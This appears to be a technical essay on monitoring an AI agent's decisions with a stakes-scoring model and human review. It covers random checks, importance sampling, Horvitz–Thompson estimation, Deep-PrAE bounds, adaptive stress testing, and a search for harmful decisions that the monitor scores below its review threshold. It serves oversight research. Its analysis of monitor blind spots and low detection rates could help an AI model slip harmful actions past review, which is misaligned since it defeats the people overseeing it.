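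The bound of 1,150 harmful decisions a week holds only if the rate of harm stayed the same all year. If the developers release a new version every four weeks, only the latest 2,000 checks apply to the current version, and the bound rises to 15,000 a week. The bound also depends on reviewers recognising every harmful decision they check. If they recognise only a share d of them, the bound on the rate of harm becomes 3/(nd), where n is the number of checks. Anthropic's testers caught 13.6% of planted dangerous commands. At that detection rate, there could be about 8,500 harmful decisions a week even if a year of checks found none. Random checks are monotonous because nearly every decision is harmless, so a firm could mix them into the ordinary queue without labelling them. It could also plant some known cases to measure d.

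The rule limits the number of harmful decisions but not how much damage they do, so any one of the 1,150 could destroy a $50 million database.

Random checks work much better against a large blind spot. The blind spot in the earlier calculation about noise made up 1% of decisions, so 500 random checks a week would include about five decisions from it, with less than a 1% chance of including none.

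Reviewers have to look for more than actual harm to notice the problem. If the agent gets one permission change in 1,000 wrong, reviewers who record only harm will typically see about 1,000 permission changes before they report anything. Reviewers who also record whether a mistake would have mattered are testing the stakes model directly, so they can report the low score the first time they see a permission change, even if the agent made no mistake.

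### Defensive mixtures

Rare-event simulation uses random draws for a similar purpose. Hesterberg (1995), in *Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions*, proposed taking a share α of the draws from the ordinary distribution p(x) and the rest from a proposal q₀(x) that favours failures. The overall distribution is then

q(x) = αp(x) + (1 − α)q₀(x)

Since q(x) is never less than αp(x), the weight p(x)/q(x) can't exceed 1/α. With α at 10%, no result has a weight above 10. The variance is also at most about 1/α times that of random testing, however bad the proposal is. Hesterberg generally sets α between 10% and 50%, with higher values for harder problems in which the proposal is less likely to fit.

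He developed the method for an electricity company that had to decide how much oil to store for the winter. In a simplified version of the company's model, shortages occurred in about 3 winters in 1,000 and could come from bad conditions in one or more of three months. When half the draws were ordinary and half came from a single proposal, the estimate of the shortage probability was about 12 times as efficient as random sampling. Replacing the single proposal with seven, one for each combination of months, raised this to about 55 times. The ordinary draws limit the damage from a bad proposal, but much of the gain comes from knowing which combinations of months can cause a shortage.

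In the two-sided example, the tester drew cases around 4 and missed the more likely failures at −3.6 or below. The table shows the results when some of the draws come from the ordinary distribution instead.

| Share of ordinary draws | Largest possible weight | Total draws for a 95% chance of seeing the missed side |
|---|---|---|
| None | no limit | about 200 trillion |
| 10% | 10 | 190,000 |
| 50% | 2 | 38,000 |
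| All | 1 | 19,000 |

Mixed sampling makes the error discoverable, but the tester still needs about 19,000 ordinary draws to find it in each of the last three cases, because the proposal contributes almost no draws on the missed side.

With 10,000 draws and α at 10%, the tester has only a 15% chance of seeing a failure on the missed side, and will otherwise still report about a sixth of the true rate. If one missed failure turns up, the estimate will be about five times too high, with a similarly large margin of error. That estimate is inaccurate, but it gives the tester a reason to investigate.

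Hesterberg suggests checking that the average weight is close to 1. Without mixing, the two-sided example would usually fail this check, because draws around 4 barely cover ordinary conditions and their average weight tends to be well below 1. With mixing, the average is close to 1 whether or not the draws include any of the missed failures, so a tester who mixes can pass the check and still report an estimate that is far too low.

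A tester may have several proposals without knowing which is best. *Optimal mixture weights in multiple importance sampling* (He and Owen, 2014) describes a result by Owen and Zhou (2000) for this situation. If the tester draws from all the proposals and uses their known distributions to correct the average, the variance stays within a fixed multiple of the best proposal's. With four proposals in equal shares, the multiple is at most four, because the best one still gets a quarter of the draws. Equal shares give the best worst-case guarantee but are conservative when there are many proposals. A firm with several stakes models could likewise divide its reviews among them, while keeping some random checks in case all the models miss the same high-stakes decisions.

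### Estimating total harm with a faulty score

Random selection also lets a firm estimate how much harm its agent does in total, including harm that nobody observes. Suppose each decision i has a known probability π_i of review, and none of these probabilities is zero. Let h_i be the harm the decision does, and let ξ_i be 1 if somebody reviews it and 0 otherwise. The estimate of total harm is

Ĥ = Σ_i (ξ_i / π_i) h_i

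Because ξ_i equals π_i on average, each term equals h_i on average, and the estimate is unbiased. This is the *Horvitz–Thompson estimator*. The stakes model can determine the review probabilities, and if its scores are wrong, the estimate is less precise but still unbiased. The firm needs to set and record these probabilities, because the correct weights are unknown if reviewers pick cases by instinct.

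Suppose the firm reviews its 9,500 highest-scored decisions and 500 of the others at random. In its estimate of total harmful decisions, each high-scored decision counts once and each random one counts about 20,000 times. If a blind spot produces 1,000 harmful decisions a week, the random checks will find one about once every twenty weeks. The firm's estimate for the blind spot will be about 20,000 in those weeks and zero in the rest. These estimates average out to the true 1,000, but there is a 7% chance that the firm will go a year without finding any.

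Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, reduce this variation by using a model's predictions. If f_i is the predicted harm of decision i, and there are N decisions, the estimated average harm is

(1/N) Σ_i [ f_i + (ξ_i / π_i)(h_i − f_i) ]

The first term takes the model's word for every decision, and the second uses the reviews to correct it. On average the correction equals the model's actual error, so this estimate is unbiased too. Its variance is

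(1/N) ( Var(h) + E[(h − f)²(1/π − 1)] )

The second part is largest when the model has a blind spot, where it is badly wrong about decisions that reviewers rarely check. For a fixed budget, the variance is lowest when π is proportional to the typical size of the model's error, √E[(h − f)² | x]. If harm is rare and binary, a well-calibrated model's typical error is close to the square root of the probability of harm, which gives roughly the same square-root rule as in the tests of simulated humanoids.

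Zrnic and Candès measured how many labels this saved compared with two kinds of random sampling, one without predictions and one that used predictions as described above.

| Quantity estimated | Labels saved, compared with random sampling alone | Labels saved, compared with random sampling plus predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of Joe Biden's messaging after the 2020 election | over 85% | about 25% |
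| Approval of Donald Trump's messaging | over 70% | about 25% |
| Relationship between age and income | about 80% | over 60% |
| Relationship between two properties of proteins | over 75% | 20–25% |

In three of the four cases, most of the saving comes from the predictions and less from the choice of whom to label. None of these quantities is rare, so the results are weak evidence of how well the method would measure a harm that occurs in one decision in a million.

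The method can also go wrong when the model is confident but mistaken, because the review probability π is then tiny where the error is large. Zrnic and Candès therefore mix the model's review probabilities with a uniform one. They tune the uniform share on past data if they have it, and use 50% when they have to build the model as they go.

*Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (Li, Zrnic and Candès, 2025) shows that selective sampling guided by a poorly trained model can be less precise than random sampling. Its method uses a first batch of labels to estimate how large the model's errors are, then chooses the mixture of random and selective sampling with the lowest estimated variance, allowing for mistakes in that estimate. As the first batch grew, the mixture moved away from random sampling. On three text-labelling tasks in which GPT-4o's stated confidence guided the sampling,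 the method was essentially never less precise than random sampling or the original selective method, which often gave wide margins of error.

This is a sensible way to set the random share when the errors that matter are common enough to appear in the first batch. If a rare blind spot doesn't appear there, it can't lead the algorithm to sample more at random. Li and colleagues also recommend a mixture that multiplies powers of the two probabilities instead of averaging them. A decision that had no chance of review before mixing still has none, unless sampling becomes entirely random. A plain average would be safer for finding blind spots, even though it did worse in their survey experiment.

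A firm might also want to know how often its stakes model ranks a harmful decision above a harmless one, which is an average over pairs of decisions. *Learning U-Statistics with Active Inference* (Wang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to averages over pairs and larger groups, and reports substantial efficiency gains on real data.

### Random tax audits

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has combined random and targeted checks for years. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) reports that the IRS audits about 15,000 tax returns a year chosen at random within groups based on income and tax credits, though the number has been falling. The IRS uses these audits to estimate how much tax goes unpaid, which a 2019 report put at $441 billion a year. It also uses them to train a risk model that helps choose which other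 returns to audit. The results of those targeted audits don't go back into the model's training data, so it avoids the feedback loop that can arise when a stakes model is trained on cases it helped select. Critics object that random audits burden honest taxpayers.

Henderson and colleagues tested whether one system could both find returns with high unpaid tax and estimate unpaid tax across all returns. They used IRS records of random audits from 2006 to 2014, so they knew the outcome for every return. Each year, a simulated agency chose 600 returns from more than 10,000 and learned the results a year later. It chose at random for the first two years, then followed one of several rules. One rule, *adaptive bin sampling*, groups returns by predicted unpaid tax, draws more often from the riskier groups, and picks at random within each group. Every return then has a known chance of selection,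 so the Horvitz–Thompson estimator applies.

The table shows how much unpaid tax each rule found and how well the agency could estimate the average amount unpaid. Bias is the average error of the estimate, and spread is its standard deviation over repeated runs.

| Choice of audits | Source of the estimate | Unpaid tax found | Bias | Spread | Audits that found under $200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
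| All random | audits | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53% |
| Highest predictions only | model | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 37% |
| 10% random, rest by prediction | model | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38% |
| 10% random, rest by prediction | random audits only | $41.3 million | 4.3% | 37.4% | 38% |
| Adaptive bin sampling | weighted audits | $40.5 million | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38% |

Choosing 10% of audits at random reduced the model's bias from 16.4% to 6.1%. The tax found was also about 5% lower, though that difference could be due to chance. Counting both bias and spread, the model's estimate with 10% random audits was typically off by about 10%, the smallest error in the table, compared with 15% for fully random audits and 25% for adaptive bin sampling. Henderson and colleagues still consider such estimates unacceptable for many public uses, because nothing guarantees that the bias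 will stay small. They could measure the bias only because they already had the results for the returns that the simulated agency didn't audit.

The agency that always followed the highest predictions also found the most tax, so relying on a score doesn't always lead to a runaway loop. Henderson and colleagues suggest that errors in the predictions and changes in the returns from year to year varied the audits enough by accident to prevent one. But nearly half the random audits found at least $200 in unpaid tax, whereas a random check of a software agent would almost never find harm. The model would therefore learn far less from each check, and accidental variety would be less likely to prevent a runaway loop.

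### An upper bound with no false negatives

Another approach treats every untested condition as dangerous until a test shows otherwise. Arief and colleagues developed this method, Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation (Deep-PrAE), to correct the kind of hidden underestimate that occurs in the two-sided example. It estimates an upper bound on the probability of failure instead of the probability itself.

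It relies on a condition called *orthogonal monotonicity*. Each test case is a list of numbers, with higher numbers for more extreme conditions. If a case fails, every case that is at least as extreme in all its numbers must fail too. Writing S for the set of failures,

if x is in S and x ≤ x′ in every coordinate, then x′ is in S

A safe test therefore guarantees the safety of all milder cases. If a drone flies safely in a 30-knot wind with a 5-kilogram load, it will also fly safely in any weaker wind with any lighter load. Each safe test marks out a box of safe conditions. Everything outside all the boxes counts as a possible failure, and this *outer set* includes every real failure. By contrast, Grushin and colleagues' percentile bounds allow criticality to exceed them at about 5% of moments.

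The two-sided example meets the condition if the tester applies it separately on each side of zero. Suppose the tester runs one test at 3.9 and one at −3.5, and both are safe. The outer set is then everything above 3.9 or below −3.5. Its probability is 0.00028, while the true failure probability is 0.00019. Two well-placed tests therefore give a valid bound that is about 50% too high, whereas 10,000 draws around 4 gave an estimate six times too low. If the tester ran no test on the negative side, that whole side would count as dangerous and the bound would be above 0.5, which would make the omission easy to notice.

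With more inputs, the boundary of the outer set becomes jagged. Estimating the set's probability efficiently requires a separate proposal at each of its *dominating points*, the most likely places for failure in each part of the set. A jagged boundary has a great many of these points, so Deep-PrAE trains a neural network on the same tests to draw a smoother one. It then adjusts the network's threshold until everything the network classifies as safe lies inside the boxes. The guarantee still comes from the boxes, so a poor network makes the bound looser but not invalid. Finally, Deep-PrAE uses importance sampling with a mixture of proposals to estimate the probability of the enlarged set, which is everything the network does not classify as safe.

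Arief and colleagues first tried Deep-PrAE on a problem with two inputs and failure probabilities as low as about 4 in 10²⁴. Its bounds always contained the true value. The cross-entropy method with a single proposal gave estimates about 50% too low, often with a reported relative error under 5%, and multilevel splitting gave estimates 30% to 40% too low. Using the boxes without the network gave valid upper bounds up to 100 times higher than Deep-PrAE's.

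The second experiment simulated a car following a human-driven one whose acceleration changes at random every four seconds for a minute, giving 15 inputs. The boxes alone had 5,644 dominating points, which the network reduced to 42. Testing whether the crash rate is below 1 in 100 million takes Deep-PrAE 1,000 simulations and about 400 seconds, compared with an estimated 3.7 months for random simulation. The relative error of about 1% measures only how precisely the method estimates its own bound, and the true crash rate could be far lower. Random simulation never produced a crash, so the bound could not be compared with a direct measurement of the true rate.

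The bound also tends to loosen as the number of inputs grows. Suppose each input varies evenly between 0 and 1, and the system passes a test with every input at 0.9. This test certifies 81% of all conditions with two inputs, 21% with 15 inputs, and 0.003% with 100 inputs. The tester has to cover the rest with other tests or count it as dangerous.

### Text and agent actions

Text has no obvious scale on which one message is more extreme than another in every respect. Adding "don't" to an instruction can reverse its meaning. Even with a suitable scale, the tester would need to know the probability distribution of the inputs. Arief and colleagues assume a distribution without heavy tails, but the sizes of files, payments and losses often have heavy tails.

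Some features of an agent's actions are numbers, such as the amount of a payment or the number of people who receive an email. A larger payment usually puts more at risk, but it isn't always more likely to go wrong. If a bank holds transfers above $10,000, a mistaken transfer of $9,000 is more likely to go through than one of $11,000. Likewise, a stronger opponent isn't always more likely to beat a Go program. KataGo won against strong opponents but lost to a weaker one that used the ring attack.

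Arief and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee doesn't cover problems that violate the condition. They suggest training a network to translate such problems into a form that satisfies the condition. That may be useful in practice, but the guarantee would then depend on the translation being right, and cases the network translates wrongly could again produce false negatives.

The condition is more plausible for what an agent can do than for what it will do. Anything an agent can do with read-only access to one folder, it can also do with full access to the server. If a security team shows that no sequence of actions can cause serious damage under one set of permissions, the same is true of any subset of those permissions. This gives a one-sided bound on severity, which a sandbox can enforce. But for most of the decisions that reach it, a stakes model needs the probability that an agent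 with broad permissions will make a mistake, and the bound doesn't provide that.

### How many random checks are worth making

Random checks may waste scarce effort because they rarely prevent harm directly. If five decisions in ten million are harmful, a random check has a one in two million chance of preventing harm directly, even if the reviewer never misses anything. Reviewing a decision near the bottom of the high-scored queue will usually prevent more harm. The case for random checks therefore depends on how likely blind spots are and what the firm can do after finding one.

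In a simple model, a new blind spot appears every Y years, only random checks can reveal it, and the firm fixes it as soon as a reviewer notices it. Each week, reviewers randomly check r of N decisions, and they notice a share d of the underrated decisions they check. On average, N/(rd) decisions in the blind spot pass before a reviewer notices it. This number doesn't depend on how common such decisions are, because a class half as common takes twice as long to find.

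Let K be the average loss from each decision in the blind spot, counting the many that turn out well, and let v be the harm that a targeted review would have prevented in place of each random check. The expected weekly cost is

rv + KN / (52Yrd)

The first term rises with r and the second falls. The total is lowest when the two are equal, which gives

r = √( KN / (52Yvd) )

The table shows the best share of 10,000 weekly reviews to assign to random checks, assuming ten million decisions a week, a d of 50% and a v of $1.

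| A new blind spot appears | Average loss of $1 per decision | Average loss of $10 | Average loss of $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every year | 6% | 20% | 62% |
| Every 10 years | 2% | 6% | 20% |
| Every 100 years | 0.6% | 2% | 6% |

The 62% is too high, because giving up that many targeted reviews would mean losing some that prevent far more than $1 of harm. Otherwise, the share depends on the square root of how often blind spots appear, so a firm that is wrong about that frequency by a factor of 100 will be wrong about the share by a factor of 10. If it has no good evidence about the frequency, a share of roughly 2% to 20% seems reasonable under these assumptions. A firm that has just changed its agent or its stakes model should expect more blind spots and start nearer the top of that range. A lower share makes sense if years of random checks on a stable system have found nothing.

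Hesterberg recommends shares of 10% to 50%, and Zrnic and Candès use 50% by default. These shares are meant for accurate measurement, and in their applications, using a draw on an ordinary case doesn't let any harm through. A firm that mainly wants to prevent harm can usually justify a smaller share.

The formula also assumes that the system runs long enough for random checks to find blind spots. At the 20% share in the middle column, reviewers make about 2,000 random checks a week. If a blind spot contains five decisions a week, they will need an average of about 39 years to notice it, and the firm will probably have replaced the agent by then. Even if the entire budget went to random checks, noticing it would take almost eight years on average. A firm that worries mainly about very rare disasters therefore has little reason to choose a larger random share, however severe those disasters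 would be.

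## Adaptive stress testing and the search for underrated decisions

Random checks could take decades to find a blind spot that contains only a few decisions a week. Developers can instead look for such decisions in a simulator, where mistakes do no harm. *Adaptive stress testing*, which engineers first used on aircraft collision-avoidance systems, searches for the most likely sequence of events that makes a system fail. It produces examples of failure but, unlike importance sampling, doesn't estimate how often failures happen.

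### The search as a Markov decision process

Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, treat the tester as a reinforcement-learning agent that tries to make another system fail. The state s is the state of the whole simulation, including the system under test. The action x is a *disturbance*, meaning anything random in the surroundings, such as a gust of wind, a sensor error or a pilot's turn. A model of ordinary conditions gives its probability, p(x | s). The tester looks for the disturbances that

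maximise Π_t p(x_t | s_t), provided that the run ends in failure

Probability matters because almost any system will fail if conditions are strange enough. An oncoming car can always swerve into the wrong lane at the last moment, and knowing this doesn't help anyone design a better car.

The reward turns this goal into numbers:

- R_E, a fixed bonus, if the run ends in failure
- −d if the run ends without failure, where d is the *miss distance*, a measure of how close the run came to failing
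- log p(x | s) at every earlier step

The log-probabilities add up to the logarithm of the product above, so the most likely failure gets the highest total. The miss distance lets the search build on near misses. The gap between R_E and −d has to be large, or an uneventful run could outscore a failure. Lee and colleagues leave out discounting, which would reduce the penalty for improbable events late in the run.

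### A worked trace

*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) applies the method to a simulated car travelling at 25 miles per hour towards a pedestrian crossing. The search controls the pedestrian's acceleration and the errors in the car's measurements of the pedestrian's position and speed. The car brakes for pedestrians in the road but ignores anyone who hasn't stepped off the kerb.

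The reward is 0 for a collision, while a run that ends without one receives −10,000, minus another 1,000 for each metre between the car and the pedestrian. Every other step earns −log(1 + M), where M is the number of standard deviations between the disturbance and its mean in the pedestrian model. Pedestrians in the model hold their course on average, with a standard deviation of 0.1 m/s² for acceleration along the road and about 0.32 metres for errors in position.

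In a simplified version, the car starts 23 metres from the crossing. The pedestrian starts 0.7 metres from the road and walks at 1.4 metres per second. Each step lasts half a second, and the car brakes at 6 m/s² once its sensors place the pedestrian in the road.

| Disturbance | Step rewards | How the run ends | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Car stops about 2 metres from the pedestrian (−12,000) | −12,000 |
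| Pedestrian accelerates towards the car at 1 m/s² | −2.4 in each of four steps | Collision in the fifth step (0) | −9.6 |
| One position reading is wrong by 0.8 metres | −1.3 in one step | Collision (0) | −1.3 |

With no disturbance, the pedestrian is 0.7 metres into the road after one second. The car starts braking about 12 metres away and stops just short of the crossing. In the last run, the wrong reading puts the pedestrian on the pavement at that moment, so the car brakes half a second later and can't stop in time. This run scores best because it needs only one modest error. It is also the most useful to developers, who could make the car slow down for people near the kerb.

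The step reward only approximates the log-probability and can rank runs wrongly. One disturbance of ten standard deviations receives a penalty of 2.4, while four disturbances of one standard deviation receive a total penalty of 2.8, even though the four small disturbances are nearly 10²¹ times as likely under a normal distribution. *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (Koren and Kochenderfer, 2019) penalises M itself, which ranks these two cases correctly.

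### Tree search and deep reinforcement learning

Lee and colleagues use *Monte Carlo tree search*, which builds a tree of the disturbances it has tried. At each point in the tree, it follows the branch with the highest value of

Q(s, x) + c√(log N(s) / N(s, x))

Here N(s) is the number of visits to the point and N(s, x) is the number of times the search has tried disturbance x there. The Q-value favours branches that have led to high rewards, and the other term favours branches the search has rarely tried. At the edge of the tree, the search adds a new point, finishes the run with random disturbances, and uses the result to update the Q-values along the path.

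The search picks seeds for the simulator's random number generator, and each seed determines a disturbance. The same seeds reproduce the same run, so a tester can return to any earlier point without seeing the simulator's internal state. Lee and colleagues needed this because the US Federal Aviation Administration had given them its collision-avoidance software only in compiled form.

However, two similar seeds can produce completely different disturbances, so the search can't make small adjustments to a promising disturbance. Deep reinforcement learning can, because it trains a neural network to output the average and spread of the disturbances at each step. The table compares the two methods in Koren and colleagues' tests.

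| Pedestrians | Simulator steps, one tree search | Simulator steps, deep learning | Best reward, tree search | Best reward, deep learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, near the road | 4.9 million | 0.8 million | −131 | −62 |
| One, further back | 18,500 | 0.8 million | −38 | −1.7 |
| Two | 16 million | 1 million | −161 | −52 |

Deep learning found a more likely collision than tree search every time. Koren and colleagues also report that it needed less than 1% as many simulator steps, but they multiplied the tree search's average by 100 to represent the repeated runs needed for confidence. Even with that multiplication, the claim doesn't hold for the pedestrian further back. A single tree search found that easy collision about 40 times faster than deep learning settled on its answer. Tree search therefore seems reasonable to try first, and deep learning seems more useful when failures are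 hard to reach or the tester wants the most likely one.

### Aircraft and language models

Lee and colleagues used adaptive stress testing on prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. They defined failure as two aircraft passing within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The search found failures in 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters and 25 of 100 three-aircraft encounters. Random simulation with the same computing time found none in the two-aircraft encounters.

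In several of these failures, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before a pilot responded to the first instruction. An instruction to climb then sent the lower aircraft towards the higher one. In some three-aircraft encounters, each aircraft received conflicting messages from the other two, and the system gave all three the same climb rate. The developers already knew about this problem and were working on it.

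The 18% figure is a poor measure of the risk of flying, because the researchers started from encounters that were likely to end in a near collision and the search then chose the pilots' manoeuvres. ACAS X was safer than its predecessor, TCAS, and became the new international standard in 2018.

*Map-Agnostic And Interactive Safety-Critical Scenario Generation via Multi-Objective Tree Search* (2026) describes how researchers have since used stress testing on cars, ferries and language models. In *Characterizing the Robustness of Black-Box LLM Planners Under Perturbed Observations*, Chakraborty, Pohovey and colleagues (2025) tested small language models that drove a simulated car on a motorway. They froze the traffic at one moment and searched among 240 versions of the prompt. These versions could leave out information such as speed or lane, add sensor noise, reorder the details, or switch between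 telling the model to drive cautiously and aggressively.

The researchers sampled five decisions from the model for each version. In searches of all the versions, Llama gave more than two different answers in about 60% of cases and Qwen in about 24%. Searches limited to a quarter of the versions found similar proportions, which suggests that testers can compare models this way without trying every version.

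Two of their three objectives reward inconsistent answers, which are easy to measure but aren't the same as dangerous ones. A model that confidently chooses to crash every time would score zero on both. The third objective uses the simulator's own rating of the model's driving, which captures harm better but only works where such a rating exists. None of the objectives includes the probability of each prompt version, so the search finds troublesome prompts without showing how likely they are. Chakraborty and colleagues suggest adding a penalty for unlikely sensor failures.

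### Failures in one system but not another

*Differential stress testing* looks for events in which one system fails and another doesn't. Lee and colleagues run two copies of the simulation with the same random seeds, one with each system. If F_A is 1 when system A fails and 0 otherwise, and F_B is the same for system B, the reward at the end is

R_E(F_A − F_B) − d_A(1 − F_A) + d_B(1 − F_B)

The tester adds the log-probabilities from both simulations during the run. The reward is highest when system A fails and system B stays far from failure, so the search avoids situations that no system could handle.

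The researchers searched 2,700 encounters for cases where ACAS X failed and TCAS didn't, keeping the ten best runs from each. Only ACAS X failed in 28 of these 27,000 runs, spread across 10 encounters. The reverse search found 39 cases where only TCAS failed, spread across 22 encounters. This agrees with ordinary simulations, in which ACAS X reduced near collisions by 17% to 54%.

The examples also showed a trade-off that isn't visible in the averages. ACAS X waits longer to alert pilots, which helps it avoid unnecessary alerts but can leave too little time when aircraft are climbing or descending very fast. A developer who replaces a stakes model could use the same approach to look for dangerous decisions that the old version flagged and the new one doesn't.

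### Unavoidable and repeated failures

Ordinary stress testing often finds failures that the system could not have prevented. In two of the three crossing scenarios tested by Koren and colleagues, the pedestrian was to blame. It also tends to find the same kind of failure repeatedly, because the most likely one keeps earning the highest reward. In *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) found both problems in a test with two cars and two pedestrians, where all 25 failures involved a pedestrian walking too close to a car that had already stopped.

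They tried a separate change to the reward for each problem. To avoid failures in which the car was not at fault, they used Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of rules that defines safe distances and the proper response when a vehicle gets too close. With their settings, a car travelling at 25 miles per hour needs about 9 metres to stop for something stationary. A run counts as a failure only if it ends in a collision and the share of time steps in which the car breaks these rules exceeds a chosen limit.

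The car was blameless in most of the collisions found without this change. With it, the car behaved improperly at some point in every collision, and in most of them for more than a quarter of the run. In one, sensor noise led the car to drive into a pedestrian without stopping. However, a rule of this kind can hide faults that its designers didn't think of, because the search no longer counts them.

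To avoid repetition, Corso and colleagues replaced the fixed reward for failure with one that grows with the average distance between the new path and the best failing paths found so far:

R = (γ/m) Σ_i D(τ, τ_i)

Here τ is the new path, the τ_i are m earlier ones, D is the average distance between matching points on two paths, and γ sets the size of the reward. The table shows the 25 failures found with each reward.

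| Kind of failure | Original reward | Reward for different paths |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian walks too close to a car | 25 | 15 |
| Car gets too close to a pedestrian | 0 | 4 |
| One car gets too close to the other | 0 | 6 |

Ten of the 25 failures now revealed possible faults in the driving system, although the other 15 were still unhelpful. Combining the two changes might leave fewer unhelpful failures, but Corso and colleagues left this for later work.

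### When the search finds nothing

If a system passes a series of random tests, the results put an upper bound on its failure rate, because each test had a known chance of finding any particular failure. Stress testing uses a search to select cases, so its chance of finding a failure that exists is usually unknown. Lee and colleagues note that when a search finds no near collision, either none was reachable or the search missed one.

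Koren and Kochenderfer's experiments indicate roughly how often the search misses collisions. They divided the possible starting conditions into 32 groups and ran three kinds of search from the centre of each. Tree search found a collision from 21 of these points, an ordinary neural network from 29, and a recurrent network, which keeps a memory of earlier steps, from 30. Tree search therefore failed at no fewer than nine points from which a collision was possible. A fourth search, which learned from all the starting conditions at once, found a collision in every group when it could start anywhere in the group.

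A search can also become much worse when the tested system changes. In *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026) trained a network to steer two ships into the path of a third ship that had automatic collision avoidance. Over five training runs, the network caused collisions in an average of 66.8% of 100 traffic situations. When they changed the third ship to avoid others by turning left instead of right, the success rate of one trained network fell from 68% to 19%. After more training with both versions of the ship, it rose to 55%. Someone who saw only the fall to 19% might have concluded that turning left was much safer.

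Suppose a tester thinks there is a 50% chance that a particular situation can lead to a collision. If the search finds 68% of possible collisions, an unsuccessful search lowers that chance to 24%. If it finds only 19%, the chance is still 45%. Neither 24% nor 45% measures how often the collision would happen in real use.

Testing only the most dangerous situations doesn't solve this problem. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) points out that such tests assume a "rational" autopilot, one that handles every easier situation if it handles the hardest. The Go programs that beat strong opponents but lost to a weak one violate a similar assumption. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) recommends spreading tests evenly over the possible inputs when testing the hardest tasks reveals nothing.

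### An objective for finding underrated decisions

A developer could use the same kind of search to test a stakes model, looking for plausible situations in which a decision does serious harm but the model gives it a low score. The objective below is adapted from differential stress testing and doesn't come from any of these papers.

Let D be the *avoidable harm* of a decision, meaning the harm it does minus the harm of the best available alternative. Let u be its stakes score, c the score above which people review it, and h the amount of harm that counts as serious. The search would

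maximise Σ_t log p(x_t | s_t), provided that D ≥ h and u < c

The disturbances x_t are now changes in the agent's surroundings, such as a renamed folder, a missing backup or an ambiguous request. A run that doesn't meet both conditions would end with the penalty

−K [ max(0, h − D)/h + λ max(0, u − c) ]

This penalty replaces the miss distance. It shrinks as the harm approaches h and as the score approaches the review threshold. K must be large enough that meeting the conditions counts for more in the search than finding likely events, and λ sets the relative weight of the two shortfalls.

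For example, suppose that reviewers see every decision scored above 0.5 and that serious harm starts at $1 million. The search might produce these four cases for the server agent:

| Case | Probability per task | Score | Avoidable harm | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent deletes the live database with an obvious command | 1 in 1 million | 0.95 | $50 million | Rejected, since reviewers would see it |
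| Agent restarts a server after the data are already lost | 1 in 10,000 | 0.1 | $0 | Rejected, since nothing could have helped |
| Agent edits a configuration file that makes customer records public | 1 in 10,000 | 0.2 | $2 million | Accepted |
| Agent deletes a spare copy an hour before a fire destroys the rest | 1 in 1 billion | 0.1 | $50 million | Accepted, but ranked lower |

Using avoidable harm serves the same purpose as the responsibility rules for cars. Without it, the search would return many disasters that the stakes model correctly scored low.

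The developer could make the search easier by inserting a plausible mistake, rather than relying on the agent to make one, and checking whether the stakes model gives that decision a high score. The same test works for scores that depend only on the situation. The developer still has to find out separately how likely the agent is to make the mistake.

A learned predictor of harm could reduce the number of compute-intensive simulations. But like the guided tests by Yang and colleagues, the search would then depend on how good the predictor is.

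### Judging the harm independently

The search needs a way of measuring D that doesn't share the stakes model's errors. If both the measure and the stakes model rate the "old copies" folder as unimportant because of its name, the search will find no harm when the agent deletes it. More searching wouldn't help, because the case would never count as a success.

If the judge instead overestimates harm, false alarms could easily outnumber real discoveries because dangerous cases are rare. This happened with the probe on mostly harmless conversations. An effective search could raise the proportion of false alarms, since it would learn which situations the judge overrates and produce more of them.

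A better judge would examine the results of an action rather than a description of it. After the agent acts in a sandbox, a program could compare the files before and after, try to restore the database from its backup, and check whether an outsider can open the customer records. People would then confirm the cases the program reports. This takes more time than asking another language model, but language models often make the same mistakes.

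Independent judgement is easier when a task has a known answer. *ProbeLLM* (2026) describes a tree search for questions that language models get wrong. The search divides its effort between areas that have produced failures and areas it has explored least, and it compares each answer with a verified reference answer. An agent's decision rarely comes with a reference answer, so the developer must build checks for each kind of harm. The search can then find unexpected routes to those harms, but not harms that nobody has written a check for.

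### Other searches for confident errors

Researchers have also looked for a model's confident errors with human help. In *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2018) study agents trained in a simulator that lacks some feature of the real world. For example, a car trained without emergency vehicles can't tell an ambulance from any other van, so it keeps driving when it should pull over.

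They call a simulated state a blind spot if the agent's action would be unacceptable in at least one real situation that looks the same to the agent. These blind spots involve mistakes in the agent's own actions, whereas a stakes model's blind spots involve mistakes in the scores it gives to decisions. Under this definition, one report of an unacceptable action is enough to label a state a blind spot, but many reports of acceptable actions don't prove that it is safe, because there may have been no ambulance in any of those situations.

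The reports come from an *oracle*, a person or better-equipped system that can see the missing feature. The oracle either corrects the agent as the agent acts or demonstrates the task. Corrections show directly which actions are unacceptable. Demonstrations are less clear, because when the oracle acts differently from the agent, the agent's action may have been equally good. They can also miss important errors if a skilled oracle never enters the situations where the agent would go wrong.

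Ramakrishnan and colleagues combined the noisy reports into an estimated label for each state, then trained a classifier to predict blind spots in states without reports. In two simulated games, the classifier predicted blind spots better than the comparison methods did, and the agent could use its predictions to decide when to request help. The method assumes that blind spots are related to features the agent can see, such as an ambulance's size or colour. If dangerous cases look the same to the agent as safe ones, the classifier can only recommend help for all of them.

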